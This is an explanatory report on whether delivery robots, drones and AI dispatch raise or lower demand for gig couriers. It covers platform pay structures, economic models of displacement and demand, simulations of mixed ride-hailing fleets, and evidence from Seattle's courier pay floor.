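# Delivery couriers and automation: do robots, drones and AI raise or lower the demand for gig workers?

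## How delivery platforms use couriers and machines

A delivery platform is a company whose app takes orders from customers, passes them to restaurants and shops, and finds a courier or machine to deliver each one. DoorDash, Uber Eats, Deliveroo (which DoorDash bought in October 2025) and China's Meituan are among the best known. Couriers carry nearly all orders, and most are self-employed and paid per delivery. Platforms now also send some orders by small sidewalk robots, larger road robots, drones, and driverless vans and cars.

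Whether these machines give couriers more or less work depends on two opposing effects. When a robot carries an order that a courier would have carried, the courier loses that delivery (the displacement effect). But if machines make delivery cheaper, faster or available in more places, people may order more, and couriers may carry some of the extra orders (the demand effect).

When the delivery market is growing fast, courier work can increase from one year to the next and still be smaller than it would have been without machines. Rijo reports in *DoorDash net income gains 91% to $466m in a record quarter* (2026) that DoorDash completed 993 million orders in the third quarter of 2026, 28% more than a year earlier, partly because of Deliveroo.

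### From the app to the door

When a customer orders and pays for dinner in the app from a restaurant a couple of miles away, the restaurant starts cooking. Meanwhile, the platform's dispatch software estimates when the food will be ready and looks for a courier who can get there at about that time. It may also batch the order, which means giving the same courier a second order from the same restaurant or one nearby, so that a single trip serves two customers.

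The courier receives an offer by phone. On DoorDash, the offer shows the guaranteed minimum pay. In most places the courier can decline it, and the software then offers the order to another courier. Paid time starts when a courier accepts. DoorDash's *Your Door to Reliable Paydays*, a guide for couriers, defines "active time" as the time from accepting an offer to completing the order. During this time the courier travels to the restaurant, waits if the food is late, collects the bag, travels to the address, finds the right door and hands over the food.

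Couriers in China worry about a different time limit, which starts when the customer places the order, according to Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026). One courier in Tianjin told the state news agency that his usual 30-minute window stretched to about 50 minutes in heavy rain. In Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026), the same man described housing compounds that kept scooters out, where he needed at least 20 minutes to walk in, deliver and walk back, even though the distance is very short on a map.

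### What the customer pays, and who receives it

Customers typically pay a fixed delivery fee plus a service fee that varies with the size of the order, as DoorDash's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) explains, and subscribers pay less for both. According to Money Digest's *How Much Money Does DoorDash Keep When You Order Restaurant Delivery*, the service fee is usually 15% of the food total, with a $3 minimum, and the delivery fee starts at $1.99. Restaurants also pay a commission on the price of the meal, which was about 15 to 30% around 2021, according to McKinsey's *Ordering in*.

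American couriers who track their earnings with the app Gridwise averaged $9.39 per delivery in the last quarter of 2025, according to the trade publication Food On Demand (2026). That included an average tip of $4.19, which leaves about $5.20 from the platform.

At these prices, a customer who orders $25 of food also pays a $3.75 service fee, a $1.99 delivery fee and the average tip, for a total of $34.93 before tax. The restaurant keeps between $17.50 and $21.25. The platform collects $9.49 to $13.24 in fees and commission, pays $5.20 of it to the courier, and has roughly $4 to $8 left for support staff, refunds, insurance, other costs and profit. This is a rough estimate because the prices come from different years and companies, but it is close to DoorDash's actual averages. Rijo calculates, as what he calls a rough indicator, that the average DoorDash order in the third quarter of 2026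 was worth $34.18, including taxes, tips and fees, and brought the company $4.65 in revenue.

In the sketch, the courier receives $9.39, including the tip, which is about 27% of the bill. Even if a robot cost nothing to run and the platform passed the whole saving on to the customer, the bill could not fall by much more than that.

### How couriers earn

DoorDash divides courier pay into base pay, promotions and tips. Base pay ranges from $2 to $10 or more per offer, depending on the estimated time, the distance and what the company calls "desirability". Couriers can choose a minimum hourly rate instead, but it applies only to active time. Promotions such as "Peak Pay" add money in busy periods for couriers who qualify. Couriers keep all their tips, which make up 45% of total pay based on the two Gridwise averages, or about half across four big platforms according to Food On Demand.

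Couriers in the Gridwise data earned $14.66 an hour, the pay for about 1.6 deliveries. Their utilization, the share of their time spent on active deliveries, was 58.69%, down from about 68% in 2019 and 2020. In an average hour, a courier was on a job for about 35 minutes and waited, unpaid, for the other 25.

If the $14.66 counts all of that time, which seems likely, the same courier was making about $25 per *active* hour. That is close to the $22, including tips, that DoorDash cited in an undated statement on the Minnesota House of Representatives website. The $14.66 and $22 figures may therefore describe much the same job, counted over different hours. Both are before the cost of fuel and the vehicle.

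### The workforce and its terms

More than 9 million people delivered for DoorDash in 2025, over 8 million of them in the United States. Very few seem to treat it as a full-time job. Public First's *U.S. Economic Impact Report 2025*, which DoorDash commissioned, found that American couriers averaged about four hours a week on deliveries in the last quarter of the year, and that the typical courier was active in about ten weeks out of 52. In its survey of 1,210 couriers, 85% had another income or responsibility, such as a job, studies, retirement or children at home.

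Those 8 million people earned nearly $20 billion, an average of a little under $2,500 each. But someone who works four hours a week for ten weeks, at $22 to $25 per active hour, earns $1,000 at most. The most likely explanation for the gap is that a minority of regular couriers makes a large share of the deliveries. These regulars have the most to gain or lose from machines, but the total of 8 million doesn't distinguish them from occasional couriers.

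China has more than 10 million delivery riders, according to Xinhua, and Meituan alone reports "millions" of active riders each month. Meituan told China Daily that its high-frequency riders earned an average of between 6,650 and 9,344 yuan a month in 2024 (about $920 at the low end), which looks more like a main income than a side income.

Self-employed couriers usually bear the costs of the job. The platform does not pay for those 25 minutes of waiting. The courier also buys the bike or car, the fuel and the repairs, though in the US some of that spending can be recovered through a tax deduction. One exception is Australia, where DoorDash promises in *How Dasher Pay Works* to raise base pay whenever fuel costs more than it did on March 6, 2026, for as long as an order of the country's labor tribunal stays in force.

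Insurance for couriers is less consistent. DoorDash says its fees help pay for insurance against on-the-job injuries. In July 2026, China extended nationwide an injury scheme that covers riders while they carry out platform orders, at no cost to them. Xinhua reports that a 24-year-old rider who hurt a knee ligament less than a month into the job took nearly half a year to recover and was entitled to about 28,000 yuan.

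Some couriers are employees. The Chinese retailer JD.com signs labor contracts with its full-time riders and pays for their social insurance. 凤凰网科技's *京东：每年投入超百亿为全职骑手、快递小哥缴纳五险一金* (2026) reports that 150,000 newly joined riders have such contracts. JD also supplies the scooter and the gear. After a JD rider in Beijing broke a bone in a traffic accident in August 2025, the company paid him his previous monthly earnings for the eight months he was off work, according to 田's *年投入超百亿元 京东为全职骑手、快递小哥等缴纳五险一金* (2026). Some DoorDash couriers are also employees, either of its local companies or of contractors. Courts and legislatures are still arguing over which status couriers should have.

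Employment status affects how couriers lose work to automation. An employer that buys robots and needs fewer riders has to lay people off, or at least stop hiring. A platform with self-employed couriers can send them fewer offers, so they wait longer between offers instead of being laid off.

### The machines

Delivery machines differ mostly in where they travel, which largely determines how fast they go, how much they carry and what people still have to do for them. The entries below are approximate, and individual models vary.

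| Machine | Speed and range | Load | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewalk robot | About walking pace; short local trips | A few bags | Load it, free it remotely when it gets stuck, come out to unload it |
| Road robot | Up to 20 mph for DoorDash's Dot; neighborhood trips | A few bags | Load it and unload it |
| Drone | Faster than city traffic, in a nearly straight line; several miles | A few pounds | Weigh and attach the package, supervise flights |
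| Driverless van | Street speeds; longer trips, often on fixed routes | Many orders at once | Load it, carry orders from the van to the door |
| Driverless car | Street speeds; across a city | A trunkful | Load it, meet it at the curb |

DoorDash designed Dot, a delivery robot about a tenth the size of a car that can use roads, bike lanes, sidewalks and driveways. DoorDash (2025) announced Dot with a first program in two Arizona cities, and also described a scale that helps restaurants check whether an order is light enough for a drone.

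A driverless delivery vehicle in China that once cost 500,000 to 600,000 yuan now costs just over 80,000, according to an industry commentator cited in China Digital Retail Report's *Instant Retail Data for 2026*. The commentator thinks machines can handle fixed routes, campuses and roads at night, but that someone still has to climb to the sixth floor of a building with no elevator.

Some couriers are paid to help machines. Ryan Green, the chief executive of Gridwise, told Food On Demand that the company has started to see earnings from couriers in Atlanta whom DoorDash sends to shut the doors of Waymo's driverless cars. The reported data on this work are still early.

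A mixed fleet combines couriers and machines under one dispatch system. DoorDash, for example, describes an "AI dispatcher" that assigns each order to a courier, its Dot robot, a drone or a sidewalk robot based on speed, cost, location and experience. In 2025 the company expected couriers to keep completing "the vast majority" of its deliveries.

### Three uses of AI

The most visible use of AI in delivery is driving the machines. Software recognizes curbs, cars and pedestrians, plans a path and decides when to stop. As this software improves, more orders can be delivered without a courier.

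Platforms also use software to assign orders to couriers, set their pay and deadlines, and reward or penalize them. This practice, called algorithmic management, affects couriers even in towns without delivery robots. DoorDash, for example, gives its top-rated couriers priority for high-paying orders, and on-time delivery is among the biggest factors in the rating. Good dispatch software can reduce waiting and raise couriers' hourly earnings. It can also help a platform complete the same orders with fewer courier hours or find the lowest pay couriers will accept.

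The third use is an AI assistant that can turn a customer's request, such as "dinner for four, no nuts, under $60", into an order. The assistant doesn't deliver anything or manage workers, but if it makes ordering easier, customers may order more, and couriers and machines would share the extra orders.

### What "courier demand" can mean

A claim that demand for couriers is rising may refer to the number of orders they carry, the hours they work, the number of couriers, or their hourly earnings. Only orders and hours measure the amount of work that platforms buy. The number of couriers depends heavily on how many people want to sign up, and hourly earnings depend on the balance between the supply of couriers and the demand for them. Hours can mean time online or time on a job, and the two need to be distinguished.

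One of these measures can rise while another falls. On one evening in a hypothetical town, couriers earn $9 per order and each order takes 21 minutes. A year later, delivery machines are in use and more people have signed up as couriers.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 1,000 | 1,300 | +30% |
| Orders that machines carry | 0 | 200 | |
| Orders that couriers carry | 1,000 | 1,100 | +10% |
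| Couriers working | 200 | 300 | +50% |
| Hours online | 600 | 750 | +25% |
| Hours on a job | 350 | 385 | +10% |
| Utilization | 58% | 51% | |
| Earnings per hour online | $15.00 | $13.20 | −12% |

There are more couriers, and together they carry more orders at the same pay per order. Their total pay has risen from $9,000 to $9,900, but their total hours online have risen faster, from 600 to 750, so average pay per hour online has fallen from $15 to $13.20.

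In the United States, a growing number of couriers may have pushed down hourly earnings for reasons that had little to do with robots. Green told Food On Demand that the market has had too many couriers since about 2021, because layoffs and the rising cost of living pushed people toward gig work. A fall in hourly earnings is therefore weak evidence that machines have reduced demand for couriers, unless one also knows how many people were logging on.

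The table doesn't show how many orders couriers would have carried without the machines. Suppose ordinary growth would have brought the town to 1,150 orders, all carried by couriers. Then the 1,100 orders they do carry are 100 more than a year ago but 50 fewer than they would have had. Couriers could therefore be right that the machines had reduced their work, even if the platform truthfully announced a record evening for them.

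## What economic theory and simulations predict

Nobody can observe how many orders couriers would have carried without delivery machines, so economists estimate it with models. They make assumptions about what the machines cost, how customers respond to prices and how workers respond to pay, then compare a market with machines to one without. For delivery, the result depends heavily on how much a machine can lower the customer's bill. With plausible numbers, the bill falls only a little, and couriers get fewer orders than they would have without machines. The exceptions are mostly cases where machines do work that couriers weren't doing.

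### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) models production as a set of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can perform. When a machine takes over a task, the displacement effect reduces demand for labor. Automation also makes the product cheaper, so firms may sell more of it and need more people for the remaining tasks. This is the productivity effect, which takes the form of the demand effect in delivery. New technology can also create tasks that people do better than machines. This reinstatement effect always raises demand for labor in the model.

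The balance between these effects changes over time. Using industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower employment growth in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

A sidewalk robot takes over the courier's trip, while restaurant staff load the order and customers unload it, without pay from the platform. Automation also creates new tasks, such as freeing stuck robots, swapping drone batteries and shutting the doors of driverless cars. Some of these are gig jobs that couriers can take. Others are regular jobs at a depot or remote-control center and may go to other people.

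### Why automation has sometimes created jobs

Industries have often added workers while automating. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) examines the American cotton, steel and car industries over periods of about a century or more. Output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, yet employment grew because people bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth. Employment fell much later, from more than 300,000 production workers in American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011.

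Bessen explains both the rise and the fall in employment by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales increase when the price falls by 1%. Suppose a better loom lets each worker make 1% more cloth per hour. In a competitive market, the price of cloth falls by about 1%. If customers then buy 2% more cloth, mills need about 1% more labor, but if they buy only 0.5% more, mills need about 0.5% less. In general, the percentage change in employment is the elasticity minus one, times the percentage gain in productivity, so employment grows only when the elasticity is above one.

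Bessen's estimates, which he calls very rough, start well above that threshold and end far below it.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

When cloth is expensive, people buy it only for the uses they value most, such as a first set of clothes. As it gets cheaper, they buy it for other purposes, such as curtains, and sales grow quickly. Eventually they have about as much cloth as they want, and a further price cut adds little to sales.

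Delivery may still be at the early, elastic stage, since people cook or pick up many meals that could be delivered to them. But while a mill that sold more cloth still needed people to tend the looms, a robot can deliver an extra order without a courier. Bessen similarly notes that once machines completely replace people in an occupation, how much customers buy no longer affects employment in it.

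Automation has rarely eliminated a whole occupation. Bessen found that of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, only elevator operator had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. However, he also named drivers among the workers whose jobs AI might completely automate in the near term. In a fleet that mixes couriers and machines, the occupation survives, but machines completely replace couriers on some orders.

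### The break-even point for couriers

A short calculation shows how much extra demand couriers would need. Suppose couriers carry all of a platform's orders, and machines then take over some of them. The result depends on five numbers:

- *s*, the machine share, which is the fraction of orders that machines carry
- *r*, the cost of a machine delivery relative to a courier delivery
- *k*, the cost of delivery as a fraction of the customer's whole bill
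- *p*, the pass-through, which is the fraction of the saving that reaches customers as a lower price
- *e*, the price elasticity of orders with respect to the whole bill

Each machine delivery saves *k*(1 − *r*) of a bill. Averaged over all orders, including those that couriers still carry, the saving is *s·k*(1 − *r*), and the average bill falls by *p* times that amount. Orders then rise by *e* times the fall in the bill. If *a* = *e·p·k*(1 − *r*), total orders grow by a factor of 1 + *a·s*. Couriers carry the fraction 1 − *s* of them, so their orders change by a factor of

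(1 + *a·s*)(1 − *s*).

This is greater than one only if *a* is greater than 1/(1 − *s*).

Suppose customers place 1,000 orders with an average bill of $30, of which $8 is the cost of delivery. Machines carry 20% of orders at half the cost of a courier, and the platform passes on the whole saving to customers. Each machine order saves $4, so the average bill falls by 80 cents, or 2.7%. With a price elasticity of demand of 2, total orders rise by 5.3% to 1,053. Machines carry about 211 and couriers about 843, which is about 16% fewer than the 1,000 couriers carried before.

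For couriers to keep their 1,000 orders, the elasticity would have to exceed about 9.4, which is higher than Bessen's estimate for cars in 1910. This threshold is far above Bessen's threshold of one because automation lowers the price much less here. In a textile mill, cutting the labor in a yard of cloth by 20% makes the cloth about 20% cheaper, but when machines take 20% of the couriers' orders, the bill falls by only 2.7%.

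The exact threshold depends on how customers respond to large price changes. The formula assumes that orders rise linearly as the bill falls. If elasticity is constant instead, the threshold is about 8.3. Studies may also measure elasticity against the delivery fee alone, which gives a smaller number for the same behavior. If the customer paid the $8 as a separate fee, an elasticity of 9.4 with respect to the bill would be 2.5 with respect to the fee. Measuring how sensitive customers are requires data from real price changes.

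Cheaper machines help couriers less than one might expect. The table gives the elasticity couriers would need at different machine costs and machine shares, assuming the same $30 bill and full pass-through.

| Cost of a machine delivery | 5% machine share | 20% machine share | 50% machine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 15.8 | 18.8 | 30.0 |
| $4 | 7.9 | 9.4 | 15.0 |
| $2 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| Nothing | 3.9 | 4.7 | 7.5 |

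If the platform keeps half of the saving, all these numbers double. If it keeps all of it, prices do not fall and so do not raise demand, and couriers in the example carry 800 orders instead of 843.

Even if customers were very sensitive to price, automation would raise demand for couriers only temporarily. With an elasticity of 10 and machines at half the cost, courier orders rise by at most about 2%, when machines carry an eighth of all orders. The gain is gone by the time machines carry a quarter, and beyond that share, couriers have less work than they had at the start.

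Ordinary growth in orders can hide the work that couriers lose to machines, as it did in the hypothetical town. In the main example, growth of about 19% would bring couriers back to 1,000 orders. At DoorDash's recent growth rate of 28%, they would carry about 1,079 orders, compared with 1,280 without the machines.

### Changing the assumptions

The formula assumes that every machine order would otherwise have gone to a courier. That is wrong if machines deliver at 3 a.m. or in suburbs where few couriers log on. If half of the machines' orders are of this kind, machines take over only 10% of the couriers' original orders, and couriers carry about 924 orders instead of 843. Couriers might even gain if machines took none of their orders and the new customers got used to ordering and did so at other times too.

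Machines may also take mostly short trips. In the example, the average order might take a courier 21 minutes, while an order that suits a sidewalk robot might take only 12. If courier costs are proportional to time, replacing a short trip saves less money, so the demand effect is also smaller. Couriers would carry about 824 orders, 18% fewer, but their hours on a job would fall by only 9% because the remaining trips are longer. Their earnings per active hour could still fall, because short trips bring in more tips per minute if people tip about as much on them as on long ones.

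Better service could attract customers even if the price stayed the same. One way to model this is to treat faster delivery as a discount. With an elasticity of 2, customers would have to value the improvement at almost $15 per machine order, on top of the $4 saving, for couriers to break even. It is hard to believe that people would value getting a $30 dinner a bit sooner that much, though they might if the alternative was no delivery at all.

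New tasks can replace some of the lost work, but the cost of a machine delivery includes the wages of the people who load, rescue and supervise the machines. If a machine delivery costs half as much as a courier delivery, it can't include more than half as much human work at the same rate of pay. Even if the whole $4 went to wages and couriers got all of those jobs, total work in the example would be about 5% below where it started.

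Whether couriers lose hours or hourly pay depends on how easily they can move between courier work and other jobs. Suppose couriers earn $9 per order and spend 600 hours online to carry the 1,000 orders, or $15 an hour. When orders fall to 843, their total pay falls from $9,000 to about $7,580. If they all stay online for the same 600 hours, they earn $12.64 an hour, and utilization drops from 58% to 49%. If they have other jobs to go to, some leave until the rest are earning $15 an hour again, and total time online falls to about 506 hours.

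Economists call this free entry. People join when the pay is better than their alternatives and leave when it isn't. A rise in courier orders may therefore not raise hourly pay for long, because better pay attracts more couriers. Hourly pay can also hold steady while machines take a large part of the work, because some couriers leave. Regular couriers who depended on those hours may then have to take worse jobs.

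### How easily machines replace couriers

The machine share is a given number in the formula, but real platforms choose it, and they have more reason to use machines when machines become cheaper or couriers become more expensive. Economists analyze such choices with the Hicks-Marshall rules of derived demand. Demand for couriers is "derived" because platforms need couriers only to deliver food.

Angrist (2024), in *Labor Demand*, a set of lecture notes for an MIT course, gives a formula for what happens to labor when the price of machines changes. If *L* is labor's share of costs, a 1% rise in the price of machines changes demand for labor by

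(1 − *L*)(σ − η) percent.

When machines become cheaper, demand for labor rises only if the price elasticity of demand for delivery (η) is greater than the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines (σ). Here η applies to delivery itself rather than the whole bill, and σ measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when their relative costs change.

Suppose machines account for 20% of a platform's delivery costs, the price of machines falls by 10%, and η is 1. If machines can easily replace couriers, with σ at 3, courier work falls by 4%. If they can't, with σ at 0.5, courier work rises by 1%. The value of σ probably varies widely by location. A robot is a good substitute for a courier on a flat street of single-family houses, but a poor one in a building with five flights of stairs. Where a machine needs a courier to complete a delivery, the two are partly complements,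 and lower machine prices are more likely to increase courier work.

The rules also predict that demand for workers responds more strongly to their own pay when machines are good substitutes, when customers are sensitive to prices, and when firms can get more machines without pushing up their price. A larger labor share of costs also strengthens the response, but only if η is greater than σ. In *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, Chirinko and Mallick (2006) found an error in Hicks's original derivation and showed that, after correcting it, Marshall's first rule does not always hold. The rules are still a useful guide to what to look for.

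The rules imply that machines can increase the amount of work couriers lose when their pay rises. With η at 1 and no machines, a 10% rise in courier pay reduces courier work by about 10%. If machines make up 20% of delivery costs and σ is 3, Angrist's formula gives a fall of about 14%. A legal minimum for courier pay could therefore reduce courier work more in a city with many robots than in a city with none. The formula assumes competitive firms that charge exactly what delivery costs them, which is a strong assumption for an industry with a few large platforms.

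### One ride-hailing platform with drivers and driverless cars

Researchers have built more detailed models of mixed fleets, mostly for ride-hailing. Their results don't carry over directly to delivery, because most of a food customer's bill pays for the food rather than the delivery. If the driver's pay makes up 70% of a fare and the other numbers are the same as in the main example, the break-even elasticity is about 3.6 instead of 9.4. Drivers therefore have a better chance than couriers of gaining from lower prices.

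*Ride-Sharing Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Wei, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) models a platform that sets fares and driver pay and can also run driverless cars at a fixed cost. Drivers can join freely, so the platform pays them just enough to match what they could earn elsewhere. When a driver and a driverless car are both available, the driver gets the passenger. The platform chooses the most profitable fleet.

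In this model, driverless cars replace drivers completely once they have a fairly small cost advantage. If drivers have a 50% chance of staying after each ride, the platform uses only drivers when a driverless car costs at least as much as a driver, and only driverless cars when they cost less than about 88% as much. It mixes the two almost everywhere in between. If drivers have an 80% chance of staying, the platform almost never mixes them, and it switches from all drivers to all driverless cars when a driverless car costs about 90% as much as a driver.

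Real platforms will probably use mixed fleets for much longer than the model implies, because it lets a platform have as many driverless cars as it wants and use any of them for any trip. Still, the model shows that giving drivers the first passenger in line protects them little if the platform also decides how many drivers to attract. *Mixed Autonomy in Ride-Sharing Networks* (Wei, Pedarsani and Coogan, 2019) later compared three dispatch rules: drivers first, driverless cars first, and passengers shared in proportion to the available vehicles. The platform's maximum profit was the same under all three.

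Dispatch matters more when drivers choose where to wait. *The Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on Ride-Hailing Platforms with Strategic Human Drivers* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) models drivers who would rather queue in a profitable area than drive empty to a quiet one. The platform can send its driverless cars anywhere, and it keeps the whole fare from their trips but only a commission from drivers' trips.

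Gao and colleagues proved that when the platform maximizes its profit, drivers get work only if all the driverless cars are fully busy. But the platform sometimes earns more by leaving the busy areas to drivers and sending driverless cars to remote places that drivers avoid. In any network of two areas, a platform that plans its driverless trips first and ignores how drivers will react loses at most 20% of its possible profit. The researchers suspect that the same limit holds for larger networks.

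By the same logic, couriers could end up with the least steady part of the work. Suppose a neighborhood has 100 orders an hour at dinner and 40 in the afternoon, and a platform owns enough robots to carry 30 an hour. If it keeps the robots busy, courier orders fall from 100 to 70 at dinner and from 40 to 10 in the afternoon. Couriers who work only at dinner lose 30% of their orders, while those who work only in the afternoon lose 75%.

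Drivers may also leave faster than a platform can replace them. UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber's Conundrum* describes a simulation of this in New York by Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin. They used 1.1 million trips from between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. on workdays in January 2020. Their simulator sent the nearest car to each request, and they predicted how drivers would respond as the number of driverless cars changed.

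With 13,000 drivers and no driverless cars, 93% of people who requested a ride got one. As the researchers added driverless cars, the platform tended to give the cars priority, drivers earned less and more of them left. When service became bad enough, the platform gave drivers priority again to keep them, until it had enough driverless cars to do without them. At the end, 9,000 driverless cars served 84% of requests. Each car served about 30% more requests than a driver had, but there were fewer cars than there had been drivers.

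Service fell by about 5% in Times Square but by 13% in Stapleton, on Staten Island. Waits rose by about a minute in Times Square and by an average of 20 minutes in some outlying areas, where simulated customers would wait no longer than 20 minutes. The simulation covers only two midday hours. Its requests come from trips that people took at 2020 prices, so it is better evidence about how drivers respond than about whether cheap rides would attract new passengers.

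The simulation suggests that a platform may have to protect couriers' earnings in its own interest, because deliveries run late if too many couriers leave before there are enough robots. The protection lasts only until the platform has enough robots.

### Rival companies and prices

A robotaxi company can also compete with a platform instead of supplying it. Noh, Tunca and Xu's *Evolution of Ride Services* models competition between a company that owns driverless cars and a platform that uses drivers. In larger markets, the platform often had the larger market share and higher profits, even when its costs were higher. The robotaxi company's entry could also reduce the total number of vehicles and make customers wait longer.

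Tunca and Xu expect platforms that use human drivers to survive competition from robotaxis. Tunca explains why in Maryland Smith Research's *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026). A platform can attract more drivers by taking a smaller commission and let the number fall when demand is low. A robotaxi company has to buy its cars and bear the cost when they stand idle. Competition lowers fares, which attracts more passengers and makes waits longer.

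That is somewhat reassuring for drivers, but a platform can survive with fewer drivers or with lower fares to share with them. The model also doesn't closely match food delivery. DoorDash already uses both couriers and machines, so its couriers don't benefit from competition between the two as Uber's drivers might. The model would better fit a drone company that sold deliveries directly to restaurants, in competition with the platforms.

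Lower costs don't always lead to lower prices. *Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing* (Lian and van Ryzin, 2025) studies a market with a fixed number of driverless cars and a flexible supply of drivers. Dispatch works better in a larger network because a car is more likely to be nearby. When drivers and driverless cars work through separate platforms, each network is smaller and loses some of that advantage.

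In the worst case, passengers paid more than they would have with no driverless cars. This happened when the two networks were separate, one company controlled all the driverless cars, and the number of drivers responded strongly enough to pay. Only a shared dispatch platform lowered prices in every version of the model, and competition among owners of driverless cars lowered them further. In the break-even formula, pass-through can therefore be zero or negative. A delivery platform with a mixed fleet has shared dispatch, which helps to lower prices, but if it also owns all the robots in town, it has less reason to pass on the savings.

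### Why workers gain in some models

UCLA Anderson Review mentions research in which driverless cars need not harm drivers, and may benefit them, depending on how the platform assigns trips. For example, drivers could benefit if the platform sends driverless cars to remote areas and leaves the busy areas to drivers. Sidewalk robots are less likely to help couriers this way because they are slow and suit short trips in busy areas. Drones have a longer range, so they could more plausibly take the distant orders that couriers decline.

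In other models, the gain depends on whom the researchers count. *Ride-Hailing Platforms*, a game-theoretic study of competing platforms, treats drivers and passengers as one group. Driverless cars harm this group if and only if the cars are expensive, whether platforms or individuals own them. When the cars are cheap, the group doesn't lose, but that could be because passengers gain more from lower fares than drivers lose in pay.

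Assuming free entry can also make workers look safe. In the model by Wei and colleagues, drivers always earn what they could get elsewhere, so driverless cars can't lower the pay of those who remain. The only harm is that there are fewer drivers. Workers in such a model can therefore be no worse off even when there is less work for them.

### Models of delivery

The few detailed models of delivery machines deal mainly with costs and logistics, and they leave less room for couriers to gain. *Joint Infrastructure Planning and Order Assignment for On-Demand Food-Delivery Services* (Liu, Shang and Li, 2025) models a platform that uses drones and couriers together, as Meituan does in Shenzhen. For an order that goes by air, a courier takes the food from the restaurant to a launchpad, where staff load it onto a drone. The drone flies to a kiosk, an automated station that stores the order, and another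 courier carries it to the customer. The platform decides where to build launchpads and kiosks and which orders to send by air.

Every order in this model needs at least one courier, and orders delivered by drone need two. In a case study of Hong Kong, drones still reduced both the number of couriers the platform needed and its costs. The drone replaces the long middle part of the trip, and couriers have more chances to bundle orders. Counting orders would be misleading because two couriers can together spend less time on an order than one courier did before.

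Drones didn't always make delivery faster. As launchpads and kiosks became cheaper, the platform opened long routes first, and average delivery times fell. It then added shorter routes because they cut its costs, but detours and waiting on these routes took more time than the flight saved, so average times rose again. Customers who care about speed might therefore not order more, and some might order less.

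*Analytical model for large-scale design of sidewalk delivery robot systems* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2023) estimates the cost of delivering food by sidewalk robot in three Manhattan neighborhoods. It assumes 285 orders over a lunch period, robots that cost $5,000 and last two years, and a top speed of 4 miles an hour. Serving these orders would take about 18 robots and cost $0.45 per order, or $1.41 including depot rent.

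A robot delivery at $1.41 would cost less than a fifth of the $8 courier delivery in the main example. If robots made 20% of deliveries and all the savings were passed on to customers, the elasticity of demand would still have to be about 5.7 to keep demand for couriers from falling.

The real cost would almost certainly be higher, because the model leaves out wages for people who load, supervise or rescue the robots. Three remote operators at $20 an hour, working for the two hours of deliveries, would add about $0.42 per order and nearly double the lower estimate. Customers also have to order between 10 a.m. and noon, and the robots deliver only to the building's lobby, between noon and 2 p.m. Many people would not accept that wait for a hot lunch. The model keeps the number of orders fixed, so it ignores any customers lost because of the wait or gained because of the price. However, it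 counts a full day's wear on the robots against a single lunch period, so robots that also worked at dinner would cost less per order.

Yang and colleagues also found economies of scale. The distance robots travel per order falls with the square root of the density of orders, so quadrupling the orders in an area halves the distance per order. That gives companies a reason to start in dense neighborhoods, where couriers probably also find it easiest to get one order after another. But on sidewalks crowded enough to halve the robots' speed, the cost per order rose by about a quarter.

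## Natural experiments with delivery prices and courier pay

In the models, couriers' prospects depend largely on how many more orders customers place when delivery gets cheaper. This is hard to estimate from ordinary sales records because other things affect both prices and orders. On a rainy Friday, for example, a platform may charge more and still get more orders, so higher prices can appear to increase demand.

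A law with a fixed starting date avoids much of this problem. When Seattle and New York City set minimum pay for couriers, platforms soon raised their fees for reasons unrelated to the weather or how hungry people were. Economists call this kind of event a natural experiment. Because these laws also changed couriers' pay, researchers can use them to study how hours and earnings adjust.

A before-and-after comparison can still mislead, because orders may have been growing anyway. Suppose weekly orders in a city fall from 100,000 to 95,000 after a fee rise, while orders in a similar city with no fee rise grow by 10%. The first city would probably have reached 110,000 without the fee rise, so the rise reduced its orders by about 14%, not 5%. Comparing the changes in two cities this way is called difference-in-differences. It assumes that orders in both cities would have grown at the same rate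 without the fee rise. Researchers can't prove that, but they can check whether the two cities followed the same trend beforehand.

### Seattle's pay floor

Seattle's ordinance took effect on January 13, 2024. Platforms had to pay at least $0.44 a minute plus $0.74 a mile, with a minimum of $5 per job. A 20-minute, three-mile delivery therefore had to pay at least $11.02. The rule covers only active time, so couriers still earn nothing while waiting between offers, and tips and bonuses don't count toward the minimum (An, Garin and Kovak, *Delivering Higher Pay?*, 2025).

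DoorDash, Instacart and Uber Eats responded by adding a flat fee of $4.99 or $5 to each order. Grubhub told the trade publication Restaurant Business that it had no separate fee. Uber Eats and Instacart also stopped letting Seattle customers tip at checkout.

An and colleagues used Gridwise records from August 2023 to July 2024, which cover several platforms and separate base pay from tips. They compared couriers who had worked mainly in Seattle with couriers elsewhere in Washington State, where no pay floor applied. Their main results are for regular couriers, who had averaged more than about 20 deliveries a month. The Seattle group had 377 regular couriers and the comparison group had 908, and the two groups had followed similar trends before the law.

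| Regular Seattle couriers | Average before the law | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay per delivery | $4.88 | +$4.09 |
| Tips per delivery | $5.13 | −$1.51 |
| Bonuses and adjustments per delivery | $0.33 | +$0.92 |
| Total pay per delivery | $10.37 | +$3.56 |
| Deliveries per month | 106 | −26% among those still delivering |
| Monthly delivery earnings | $1,072 | No lasting change |

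Pay per delivery rose by about a third, but couriers who kept working made about a quarter fewer deliveries, so their earnings stayed about the same. Couriers earned more in the first month, before their deliveries fell.

The table understates how much base pay rose in Seattle, because couriers in the Seattle group made only about half their deliveries there. They made most of the rest in the surrounding county, where the pay floor didn't apply. For deliveries in the city, average base pay rose from $5.37 to $12.52.

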